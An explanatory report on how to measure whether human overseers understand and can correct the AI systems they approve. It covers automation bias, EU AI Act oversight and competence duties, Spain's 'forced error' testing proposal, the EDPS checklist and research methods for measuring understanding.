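# Measuring whether human overseers understand the AI systems they approve

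## What is an overseer supposed to do, and why is their competence in doubt?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means making a person, the overseer, responsible for approving an AI system's outputs, watching it run, overruling it or switching it off. Police forces, job centres and hospitals have relied on this arrangement, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for "high-risk" systems, the law's term for AI in regulated categories such as hiring, credit and medical devices. The requirement assumes that overseers can tell when the system has gone wrong. Holding the role doesn't show that someone can do this, and decades of research on people who supervise machines give reasons to doubt it. Measuring whether a particular overseer can do it starts with establishing what the work involves.

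### Three jobs under one name

Take an invented welfare office that uses an AI system to read benefit applications and propose an award for each. An official opens every proposal, compares it with the claimant's file, and approves or rejects it. She is reviewing single outputs. Her team leader never opens a file. He watches the weekly totals and can suspend the system if, say, the awards proposed for part-time workers suddenly drop, so his job is monitoring a running system. Before either of them started, the head of the department read the provider's test results and authorised the office to use the system at all. That was sign-off before use. ("Provider" is the EU term for whoever develops a system and markets it. The welfare office is the "deployer".)

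Each job needs its own kind of knowledge. The official must know benefit rules and the claimant's circumstances, the team leader must know what normal output looks like, and the head of department must be able to judge whether the tests covered the cases the office will meet. The oversight framework *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between the first two with an AI system that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. Bad audio, especially from applicants whose first language is not English, leads to transcription errors that can lower the score. A hiring manager can notice that one recording is hard to hear, but only a technician looking at many scores together can see that a whole group's ratings have shifted.

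Most of the worry is about oversight of systems already in use. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that this stage matters most because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. Approval before deployment can be relied on even less for AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that no tester can list in advance everything such a system might do.

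### Understanding, detecting, intervening

An overseer's competence has at least three parts, though people often speak of it as one thing. Understanding a system means knowing how it behaves and where it tends to fail. Detecting an error means recognising that a given output is wrong. Intervening effectively means taking an action that leads to a better outcome than the output would have. An overseer may be able to do any one of these without the others.

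An official who knows that a claimant's employer closed last month can detect a wrong award without understanding how the system arrived at it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, was close to the opposite case. It compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. According to the EDPS, staff in theory had both the power and the understanding to override it, but many processed notices without proper review because managers' targets rewarded volume. In Poland, job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could override the category on paper, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it, so an adviser there could spot a mistake and still have to leave it uncorrected.

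An overseer can intervene usefully without understanding the system or first detecting an error. If the welfare office picks one proposal in twenty at random and recalculates it by hand, it will correct some wrong awards that nobody suspected.

Intervention can also do harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the backup pumps that the automatic system had started. More than a third of the uranium core melted. The operators knew something was badly wrong and had the means to act, but they made it worse because they did not understand the plant's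 state.

### The four outcomes of a review

The official can approve or reject a proposal, which may be right or wrong, so there are four possible results. In the invented figures below, the system makes 1,000 proposals in a month and 50 are wrong, a failure rate of 5%.

| | Official rejects | Official approves |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal is wrong (50) | 30 caught | 20 missed |
| Proposal is right (950) | 38 rejected by mistake | 912 rightly accepted |

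Her catch rate, the share of wrong outputs she rejects, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Her false-alarm rate, the share of right outputs she rejects, is 38 out of 950, or 4%. The 20 wrong awards she approved are cases of over-reliance, which means accepting wrong AI output, and the 38 mistaken rejections are cases of under-reliance. The office's log would record only 68 rejections and 932 approvals, so drawing up the table requires someone to establish independently which proposals were wrong.

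Automation bias, one cause of over-reliance, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or in a much-quoted definition, to use it "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The official may also miss a wrong award without any bias, because the file lacks the document that would expose it. Expertise does not seem to protect people from automation bias. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy dropped significantly, whatever their level of experience. It is reasonable to check a system less closely when it is nearly always right, but this makes its rare errors easier to miss.

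### What an overseer needs

The most widely used account of what makes oversight work is *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), written by computer scientists, lawyers, psychologists and philosophers. The paper starts from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argues that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

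The overseer must have causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A working stop button provides this, but a broken one is only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", as is an objection form that the organisation ignores by default. The overseer also needs epistemic access, which is sufficient but not necessarily complete knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Finally, the overseer must have fitting intentions, wanting to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests their due weight. For the benefits official, this means that her rejections take effect, her files contain the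 right documents, her workload lets her stay alert, and she gets no bonus for speed.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list because they regard it as something that makes the conditions easier to meet, so that a competent person is more likely to gain epistemic access and keep it. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't say how much is enough in a given setting. That is reasonable for a definition, but it gives no pass mark for testing an overseer. Testing is also difficult because epistemic access covers both knowing how a system tends to fail and knowing that it is failing now, and a person can have one without the other, as in the cases above.

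Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and then watches what the intervention changed. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. In a benefits case, for example, the claimant's payslip has to be in the file, the official has to see that its figure differs from the one the system used, and she has to realise that the difference makes the award wrong and is not just a one-off bonus. They compare monitoring to a signal detection task, in which a person has to pick out a signal from background noise. To intervene, the overseer must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible at that moment without taking too much time or money.

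The two accounts also differ on what "effective" means. Sterz and colleagues use it to describe the overseer's state. Gaube and colleagues judge it by results, meaning fewer and less severe harms, and set out three levels of ambition: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and "synergy", where person and system together outperform either alone. The invented official catches errors but probably doesn't achieve synergy. If a mistaken rejection counts the same as a wrong award, the office now makes 58 mistakes a month, where the system alone would have made 50. If a rejection only triggers a manual recalculation, the 38 mistaken rejections take up staff time and cause claimants some delay, and the total looks much better. The public cares about results, but they are a noisy measure of how well a person oversees, because harms may also fall when the provider fixes the software.

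### Grounds for doubt

Lisanne Bainbridge gave the oldest reason for doubt in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She observed that organisations install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator, who now gets less practice, to check that it is doing the job well. The standard illustration is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and control passed from the autopilot to the crew, whose two younger pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. One of them raised the nose, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. Elish recounts how the stall warning then misled them further. The aircraft's angle became so extreme that the computer discarded the reading and stopped the warning, which came back each time a pilot correctly lowered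 the nose.

A version of this problem also occurs in office work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 82 student answers that an AI system had graded and 20 minutes to check the marks, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. These were small design workshops, and they provide more evidence about how the task feels than about how many errors people catch.

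The user of an AI agent is commonly also its overseer, approving one request after another so that the work can continue. Mitchell and colleagues describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, and argue that long use of AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. Their work is a position paper, and some of its evidence is preliminary or self-reported by users. But effort alone does not guarantee that an overseer will find a problem. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected outputs without producing the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

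Sterz and colleagues cite some encouraging studies, including some in which operators identified a machine's errors and others in which practice on known errors helped. Still, the evidence above suggests that lawmakers have assumed a lot about what overseers can do. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto complain that the AI Act credits overseers with almost superhuman capacities.

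### Who takes the blame

If an organisation appoints an overseer who cannot do the job, the public loses a safeguard and the overseer may be blamed when the system fails. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person is blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error, though operators could not see the plant's condition from the control room and managers had ignored recurrent trouble with the filters.

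The human operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that no dose had gone out. The blame fell on the manufacturer. The technician could not have known, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had already traced the fault after months of inquiry.

The first death caused by a self-driving test car is a harder case. In March 2018 an Uber vehicle with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly. Its design ruled out emergency braking and relied on the driver, who was looking down towards her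 phone until about a second before the collision. The board named her distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's ineffective oversight of its drivers and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a machine that usually works. Prosecutors said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019). The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). She was partly to blame, since she could have watched the road. But she alone received a criminal penalty, although the company had built a system that depended on unbroken attention during long, uneventful drives, when lapses are predictable.

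Experiments with mock jurors suggest that information changes how people assign blame. In one, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and nearly three-quarters did when an AI system had spotted the bleed. When the AI had also missed it, half sided with the patient, falling to a third when participants were told how often the AI's "nothing found" results were wrong. A follow-up with 282 people, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, varied when the radiologist read the scan. Nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who read it only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also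 read it beforehand. One of the researchers, Grayson Baird, warned that such reactions push doctors towards agreeing with the AI. The participants were laypeople judging invented cases, and the error rates they saw were the AI's, not the radiologist's.

Measuring overseers' competence is a matter of fairness as well as safety. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so largely the same facts determine whether an overseer can protect anyone and whether it is right to blame them. Suppose a welfare office had tested its officials and found that attentive, well-trained ones catch 30 wrong awards in 50 at the normal workload. Missing some wrong awards would then be a normal result of the job, and whoever designed the job should fix it. This fits the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making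 (ADM)* (2026), which asks that failures lead to "systemic reviews, not scapegoating". An official who caught only five of the same 50 would be more to blame, but without the test nobody could tell whether the job or the official was at fault.

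## What do EU rules and early guidance ask of overseers?

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand the system, notice its failures and stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to competent people, but the Act sets no test for either duty. As the text stands, the hypothetical welfare office could plausibly comply without finding out whether its official catches 30 of 50 wrong awards or only five.

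### What Article 14 requires

Article 14, the Act's provision on human oversight, is mostly a rule about product design. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current to 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A provider can build oversight measures into the product, such as a stop button, or identify measures for the deployer to adopt, such as a second reader for doubtful cases.

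Paragraph 4 lists five things overseers should be able to do. The provider must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do them. The word "enabled" matters because an official with a clear manual, a good display and a working override button can still miss most of the wrong awards.

| Provision | What it covers | Ability or product feature? |
|---|---|---|
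| 14(4)(a) | Understanding what the system can and cannot do, and monitoring it for anomalies | An ability, but the duty is only to make it possible |
| 14(4)(b) | Staying aware of automation bias | A state of mind, but the duty is only to make it possible |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpreting outputs correctly | An ability, but the duty is only to make it possible |
| 14(4)(d) | Deciding not to use the system, or overriding an output | An option that the product must leave open |
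| 14(4)(e) | Intervening, or bringing the system to a safe halt | A product feature |
| 14(5) | Two people separately verifying a biometric match | An act by competent people |

An inspector can check point (e) by pressing the stop button. Point (d) is nearly as easy to check in the product, though managers can still forbid overseers from using that option, as some did in the Polish job centres. Points (a) and (c) are harder to check because they describe what the overseer should achieve, which is to "properly understand" the system and "correctly interpret" its output. A manual that nobody can follow would not enable overseers to do this, so a provider would presumably have to show that suitable people can reach this understanding. Article 14 does not oblige anyone to show that a particular official has reached it.

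Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately confirmed it. The paragraph sets no standard of accuracy for these two people, who may both be inclined to trust the machine. The requirement also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

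### Competence, literacy and paperwork

A different article requires competence of the overseers themselves. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". But the article doesn't define "necessary", and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

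Article 26 also obliges deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions for use, to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The logs would help an investigator reconstruct what the welfare official did, but not determine which of her decisions were right.

According to an article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams in practice point to an organisation chart and assume that it satisfies the competence duty. This is a practitioner's impression, not a survey finding. If it is accurate, their evidence shows who holds the oversight role and perhaps who has authority, but not whether that person is competent or trained.

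Article 4 contains a broader duty on "AI literacy", which covers the staff of every provider and deployer, whatever the risk of the system. The original version obliged organisations to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, weakened this to a duty to take measures that "support the development" of literacy. Organisations must consider their staff's knowledge and training, the context of use and the people whom the system will affect, but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to the regulation's preamble, a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

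That concession is sensible for an office worker who uses a translation tool, but it also means that Article 4, the only one of these duties that already applies, sets no minimum standard for overseers. An employer can probably comply by offering a course without an exam. The wording of the separate competence duty in Article 26 has not changed.

Providers must also draw up technical documentation showing that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14. Small and mid-sized companies may supply it in simplified form. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this documentation includes the system's expected overall accuracy, its accuracy for particular groups and foreseeable unintended outcomes. Overseers need this information. The welfare office could learn from it that about 5% of proposed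 awards will be wrong, but not how many of those errors a trained official is likely to notice.

### Which systems the duties cover, and from when

The Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III or is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, essential services and law enforcement.

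Under draft guidelines on classification that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, a deployer cannot avoid the high-risk rules by having a person approve every output. As the law firm Arthur Cox summarises the reasoning, human involvement cannot change the purpose or area for which a system is intended, so it has no effect on the classification. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, also reads the draft as treating human oversight as a condition of complying with the rules rather than an exemption from them. The welfare office's system would therefore remain high-risk even though an official opens every proposal.

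Under Article 6(3), a system with an Annex III use is not classed as high-risk if the provider's own assessment finds no significant risk and the system meets one of several conditions. One condition covers systems not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". A provider could therefore rely on human review to avoid the rules meant to make that review effective. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system that officially only supports them, and that the exemption sets no standard for the reviewer.

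The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The Omnibus, which Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Its official text sets these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, previously 2 August 2026.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, previously 2 August 2027.

The preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. Many overseers will wait longer. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. If the welfare office had bought its system in 2026 and the design stayed the same, the competence duty would not bind the office until then.

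Some products may face different oversight rules. The Omnibus moves machinery out of the AI Act's main regime, and the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission may limit Article 14 where existing product law protects people at least as well. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so the duty to choose competent overseers would still apply.

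### The missing guidance

The Act obliges the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and one might expect those guidelines to explain what "necessary competence" means. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Commission promised later guidelines on requirements and obligations, but it appears not to have issued any by early December 2026. The classification guidelines will not be binding, and neither would guidelines on oversight, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

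A technical standard could have more practical force, because under EU product law a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The relevant draft is prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The Spanish AI supervision agency AESIA (2025) described it as "currently under development" in a guide revised in December 2025, and little public information about its progress has appeared since. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed for more openness in how such standards are developed.

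### Can anyone prove automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They doubt it will be easy to enforce, partly because the duty falls on the provider when it should fall on the deployer instead, or on both. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but psychologists also trace automation bias to workload, tiredness, training and whether people must answer for their decisions, most of which the deployer controls. Only Article 14, which applies to the provider, mentions the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would read the deployer's competence duty together with Article 14, so that deployers must also address the causes they control. They call this reading plausible, but no court has yet had the chance to confirm it.

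Another worry is that providers will just put a warning about automation bias in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so providers have to consider whether their measures work. The article can also be read more narrowly, as requiring providers only to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias. Thephrase "are enabled" supports this narrower reading, while "effectively overseen" in Article 14's first paragraph supports Laux and Ruschemeier's.

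Proof is difficult on either reading, because awareness is a state of mind and a single wrong approval will rarely establish automation bias. The official might have made the same mistake without any AI. Researchers detect the bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, and re-enacting a workplace's decisions after an accident would be expensive. There is also no standard test for the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier mention the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure unconscious prejudice, as a warning, since researchers still dispute how well its scores predict behaviour. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers had learned about automation bias or check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention.

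A court would also need to know what the right decision was, because people can't agree that an overseer was biased in accepting an output unless they agree that the output was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from hiring. A provider promises that its system will select every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise. The employer's overseer may still judge the selection fair, and with numbers this small, inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The provider's threshold doesn't settle the legal question either, because EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio.

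These difficulties partly justify the Act's loose wording. Scientists do not yet know enough about what causes automation bias in work with AI, or how to correct it, for lawmakers to prescribe a remedy. The causes that matter probably differ between a hospital and a job centre, and a fixed list of measures would miss some of them. A strict rule against over-reliance could also push people into rejecting good outputs, which harms the deployer and the people whose cases it decides. Laux and Ruschemeier accept much of this, but point out that loose wording leaves it uncertain what the law requires. They propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research, so that the duty becomes stricter as knowledge improves. They suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement empirically, though they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to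 accept the cost.

The argument for flexibility is stronger for causes and remedies than for results. Lawmakers could require a deployer to measure how many errors its overseers catch without prescribing how to improve that number. This would also reduce many of the problems of proof, which come from trying to explain a past decision. A deployer that plants errors knows in advance which outputs are wrong, and it can count the misses without establishing whether bias, fatigue or an incomplete file caused them. Cases like the hiring example would remain difficult, because a deployer can't plant an error unless people agree that it is one.

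### "Meaningful" involvement in data protection law

Older EU law also depends on human involvement, but for a different purpose. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing. An organisation might try to avoid this restriction by having a person sign whatever the system proposes, so it matters whether that person really decides. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the source of the Robodebt and Polish cases, defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality. It reserves "effective" for involvement that has a tangible good influence on outcomes.

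Laux and Ruschemeier read the Court of Justice's 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, to mean that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the loan decision depends decisively on it. They think this applies even when a bank employee has real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a deployer could satisfy the AI Act's oversight articles and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

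An overseer can also be genuinely involved in a decision without being competent to make it. Suppose the welfare official reads every file and makes up her own mind, but knows the benefit rules poorly and catches only five of 50 wrong awards. Her involvement is arguably genuine under Article 22, but she is a weak overseer. Data protection law therefore provides no measure of competence that could be used for the AI Act. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the required level of involvement remains unclear, and that outsiders can hardly ever prove that a human made a given decision.

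### What rule-makers tend to assume

The TechDispatch warns that rules built on simplistic assumptions about oversight will produce unclear or insufficient duties, though it does not offer a legal interpretation. It describes a dozen such assumptions. Two concern the technology: that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand control to a person when it meets an unusual case. A system may be unable to recognise that a case is unusual. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal.

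Most of the other assumptions concern how people and systems work together. The EDPS argues that automation affects human judgment, that people and machines together do not necessarily outperform either alone, and that explanations do not reliably improve oversight. A decision can also be automated even if a person signs it. In 2017 police in Durham, England, began using HART, a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating.

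A formal role can also carry no real power. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

The remaining assumptions are that overseers know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions. Since 2010, courts in the Basque Country have used a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. Judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores, which overseers should be able to do under Article 14(4)(c). On intentions, the EDPS cites an experiment by the Commission's Joint Research Centre in which professionals were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones.

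Most of the EDPS's examples are known failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often oversight fails, but they do show that each assumption has been wrong somewhere, with serious consequences. The EDPS also objects to using overseers to excuse a poor product. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to catch the mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge its recommendations.

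### AESIA's forced errors

The guide that AESIA revised in December 2025 contains the most concrete proposal so far for testing overseers under the AI Act. The guide grew out of Spain's pilot "sandbox", in which companies work through the Act's requirements with authorities and advisers. AESIA suggests that a high-risk system may include a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The tester knows which outputs are wrong and checks whether the overseer rejects these seeded errors. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer runs it before the system goes live and again as a training exercise, and analyses how people respond.

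In one of AESIA's examples, a system that manages an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose to a doctor based on abnormal blood values. The doctor must notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the correct one. In the other example, which resembles the invented welfare office, the system proposes an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the official must notice this and supply the right range. Both exercises require the overseer to detect and correct an error, which is closer to the real job than giving a yes-or-no answer.

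AESIA limits the mode to test environments, with data and cases like those in live use, because a mistake planted in live work could lead to a real one. This protects claimants, but overseers will probably know they are being tested and may check more carefully than usual.

One successful response to a planted error is weak evidence that a person's vigilance is sound, but AESIA's guide treats it as demonstrating this. An official who catches 60% of wrong awards would fail a single-error test four times in ten. An official who distrusted every proposal and recalculated it by hand would always pass, because the guide includes no measure of how often people reject correct outputs. It also doesn't specify how many errors to plant, how obvious they should be or what score is good enough.

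The guide presents forced errors as a measure against automation bias, under Article 14(4)(b). For the duty in 14(4)(a), that overseers understand what the system can and cannot do, AESIA refers readers to its separate guide on transparency, which concerns the information a system provides. The guide addresses understanding mainly through training. AESIA wants courses on the system's design, monitoring screens and governance, followed by an evaluation to confirm that people have absorbed them, with special attention whenever a new version arrives. Such an evaluation could show that the official knows how her screen works even if she doesn't know which claimants the system tends to get wrong.

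AESIA also recommends that in high-risk uses a person validate each action, even when the volume is high, since harm may be hard to reverse. This is demanding, given that participants in the grading workshops found checking everything ineffective. AESIA also asks that the system record both its own proposal and the person's final decision, which would at least let someone study the differences later. The guide's closing list of 32 documents that providers and deployers can prepare includes a manual describing the forced-error mode, but no record of how the overseers scored.

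### The EDPS's checklist

The EDPS's May 2026 checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions that use automated decision-making, with or without AI. Several of its items would produce evidence about overseers, and some go beyond what AESIA proposes.

An institution should set performance indicators for oversight, such as "error detection rate" and "override frequency", and report them to management. It should periodically test how operators decide without the system's help, which could show whether they can still judge cases themselves. It should also introduce simulated anomalies regularly and record how accurately and quickly operators respond. The EDPS says these anomalies must not harm operators' performance or affect individuals. An institution could therefore plant errors during live work if it can keep them from affecting real people, whereas AESIA allows planted errors only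 in a test environment.

Other items cover working conditions, such as a maximum workload for each shift and a rule that operators do nothing else while overseeing. Operators should have authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. When the system changes, the institution should reassess its oversight arrangements, because an update can make earlier training obsolete. For the same reason, a high catch rate measured before an update may be a poor guide to how well operators will catch errors afterward.

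Of the two example indicators, override frequency is easy to calculate but doesn't show whether the overrides were correct. The welfare official rejects 68 of 1,000 proposals, and her override frequency would still be 6.8% if every rejection were a mistake. An error detection rate is much more informative, but the institution can calculate it only if it knows which outputs were wrong. The EDPS suggests auditing a sample of decisions, perhaps 10%. At the welfare office, a random sample of that size would contain about five wrong proposals a month, of which the official would have missed about two. Five cases are too few to tell whether a good monthly result reflects skill or luck, so most of the evidence would have to come from planted errors.

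Neither AESIA's guide nor the EDPS's checklist is legally binding, and the EDPS states that its checklist is not a formal compliance tool. Neither document sets a pass mark, so an institution can tick the checklist's box for having an error detection rate whether the rate is 90% or 10%.

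## How can a person's understanding of an AI system be measured?

The EU AI Act sets no test of whether overseers understand a system, but researchers use several. They ask people how well they understand a system, quiz them on facts about it, or have them predict what it will do. Researchers designed most of these studies to compare explanations, meaning anything shown with an output to convey why the AI produced it, and few to grade individuals. An employer who uses these methods may have to judge one official from 20 answers, whereas a study can average over thousands.

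### One system, six questions

In this invented example, a lender uses an AI system that estimates each applicant's risk of default and recommends rejecting anyone above 50%. A loan officer accepts or overrides each recommendation. The provider's tests found that 5% of recommendations are wrong. Among self-employed people, who make up a tenth of applicants, 20% are wrong, because the system treats a month without income as a sign of unemployment. The table gives one test item of each type, ordered roughly from the weakest evidence of understanding to the strongest.

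| Measure | Item | Scoring | Guessing gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | "I understand how the system reaches its estimates." Answer from 1 to 7. | The number chosen | No right answer |
| Knowledge quiz | True or false: the system uses the applicant's payment history. | 1 point for "true" | 50% |
| Forward simulation | A salaried applicant earns €30,000, wants to borrow €8,000 and has missed one payment. Will the system put the risk at 0–20%, 21–40%, 41–60%, 61–80% or 81–100%? | 1 point for the range the system gives when the lender runs the case | 20% |
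| Counterfactual simulation | The system put this salaried applicant's risk at 35% and recommended approval. Would it still do so if she had two months without income? | 1 point for matching the system's output on the changed application | 50% |
| Failure prediction | One applicant is salaried and another is self-employed with irregular income. Whose recommendation is more likely to be wrong? | 1 point for the self-employed applicant, based on the provider's error rates | 50% |
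| Situation-awareness probe | The screen goes blank during a simulated shift. Over the last 30 applications, did the share of recommended rejections rise, fall or stay level? | 1 point for the answer that matches the log | 33% |

A usable test would need many items of each type, because someone who guesses at 20 yes-or-no questions will get 14 or more right about 6% of the time. The lender should also keep the six scores separate, because combining them can let a high score hide a low one.

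### Ratings and quizzes

Self-ratings measure how well people feel they understand a system. Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, had 80 students play patients of a simulated diagnostic AI, which first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome and later changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease. To measure understanding, they asked how far the students agreed with statements such as "I understand why MediBot changed its mind". Students who had received explanations agreed more, but the ratings don't show whether they understood more or agreed because they remembered getting a reason.

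People often think they know how a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for it in people using an AI system much like the invented lender's. Participants, most of whom had little practical knowledge of AI, explored a model that predicted loan defaults. Coloured cells showed how much each fact about an applicant had raised or lowered the predicted risk. The 107 online participants then rated their understanding at an average of 4.75 out of 7, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the model's inputs. They answered an average of 2.66 out of eight prediction questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

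Answering those questions barely changed the online group's ratings, but seeing the results lowered the average to 3.64. Another 40 people, who took part under supervision, averaged 2.85 right answers, only slightly more than the online group. Their average rating had already dropped from 4.60 to 3.95 when they had to write down how the model worked. Self-ratings are therefore more realistic after people have tried to explain the system and seen their test scores, but by then the lender has the scores and little need for the ratings.

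Ratings can also fail to show real learning. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants rated their understanding the same before and after they saw explanations, yet told the researchers it had improved. They had discovered how much there was to know and raised their standard for "good understanding".

One advantage of a knowledge quiz is that its questions have right answers. For *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) wrote a seven-question quiz about an AI writing assistant. Four questions covered how to use the assistant, and three covered how it worked, such as whether it filtered the language model's suggestions before displaying them. Participants could answer "I don't know", which gave them less reason to guess. But they took the quiz shortly after watching a training video, and some had seen a version of the video that contained all the answers, so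 a quiz like this measures how well people remember what they were told.

### Predicting what the system will do

In forward simulation, a person predicts the system's output for a new input, and the score is the share of predictions that are correct. The test measures the person's working idea of how the system behaves, even if they can't put it into words.

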